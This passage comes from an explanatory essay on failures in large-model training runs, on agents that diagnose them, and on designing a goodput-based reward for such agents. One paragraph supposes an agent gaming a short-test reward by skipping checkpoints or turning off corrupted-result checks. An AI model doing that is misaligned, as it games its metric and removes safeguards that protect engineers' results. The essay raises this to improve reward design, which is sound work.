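Corrupted results are rarer and harder to notice. A faulty chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to this, though other cases may have gone undetected. Sudden jumps in the loss can also come late in training. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM reports about 20 of them, at irregular intervals, while training the largest model. Each time, the engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data.

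Agents already seem useful for some of this work. According to Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag by testing one setting at a time. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect two to three days. Huang and Gu report that their agents reached useful conclusions within minutes. Both companies picked these cases themselves, and Huang and Gu say that some needed repeated analysis and correction before the agent got them right. Still, the examples suggest that agents can learn to diagnose failures without a reward for training speed.

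Engineers also have to notice a slowdown before they can fix it. Pedersen and colleagues found that only about 20% of the workloads on NVIDIA's clusters reported their MFU. Their hardware-based estimate covers the rest, and it revealed a job whose efficiency had fallen by a factor of 2.5.

### Goodput as a reward

Goodput includes much of what step time leaves out, since it falls whenever a job crashes, hangs or repeats work. It can also offer larger gains than tuning a good recipe. Raising Beam's overall goodput from 77.0% to 92.3%, its level over the last fifth of the run, would complete the same training in 17% less time, equivalent to a 20% increase in speed.

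A change in the failure rate takes a long time to observe. Suppose an agent's change prevents a fifth of all failures. If failures occur at random, confirming this with the same error limits as in the section on noise requires a comparison long enough for about 280 failures. At Beam's rate, that takes 59 days on 6,144 GPUs for each of the two versions. Even confirming a change that halves the failures takes about eight days. Using more GPUs would shorten the wait, but the total GPU-hours would stay the same.

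Shorter tests would reward the wrong behavior. At Beam's failure rate, 82% of one-hour tests would finish without a failure. In those tests, a job that never saved checkpoints would have the highest goodput, because saving them takes time. An agent could also raise goodput by turning off the checks for corrupted results, since stopping to investigate counts as lost time.

A more practical reward would measure the parts and calculate the total. The lost share of time is roughly

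δ ÷ τ + (τ ÷ 2 + R) ÷ M

Here δ is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, τ the time between checkpoints, R the time to restart and M the average time between failures. The first term is the overhead from saving checkpoints. The second is the overhead from failures, which comes from restarting and redoing the work since the last checkpoint, on average half an interval. A short test can measure δ, and also R if it deliberately stops a process. Past runs on the cluster provide M.

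With a failure every 5.1 hours, a restart of 9.7 minutes as in Beam, and an assumed one minute to save, the best interval between saves is about 25 minutes, and the job loses about 11% of its time. Beam lost 23% of its time, an average of 70 minutes per recovery. Its typical restart was quick, so much of the loss must have come from repeated work, a few long outages and other delays that the formula doesn't capture. An agent rewarded with the formula could learn to save and restart quickly, but it would get no practice with long outages.

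Past incidents could provide that practice. A developer could give the agent the logs of a failed job and reward it for naming the cause that engineers later confirmed, such as the four servers in Huang and Gu's case. For faults like the debugging flag, a program could reproduce the crash and check whether the agent's fix stops it. Both rewards are verifiable and need far less compute than weeks of training, but neither measures speed. They also depend on having enough well-understood incidents, and an agent could learn to fix familiar faults without learning to handle those that appear for the first time on a larger cluster.
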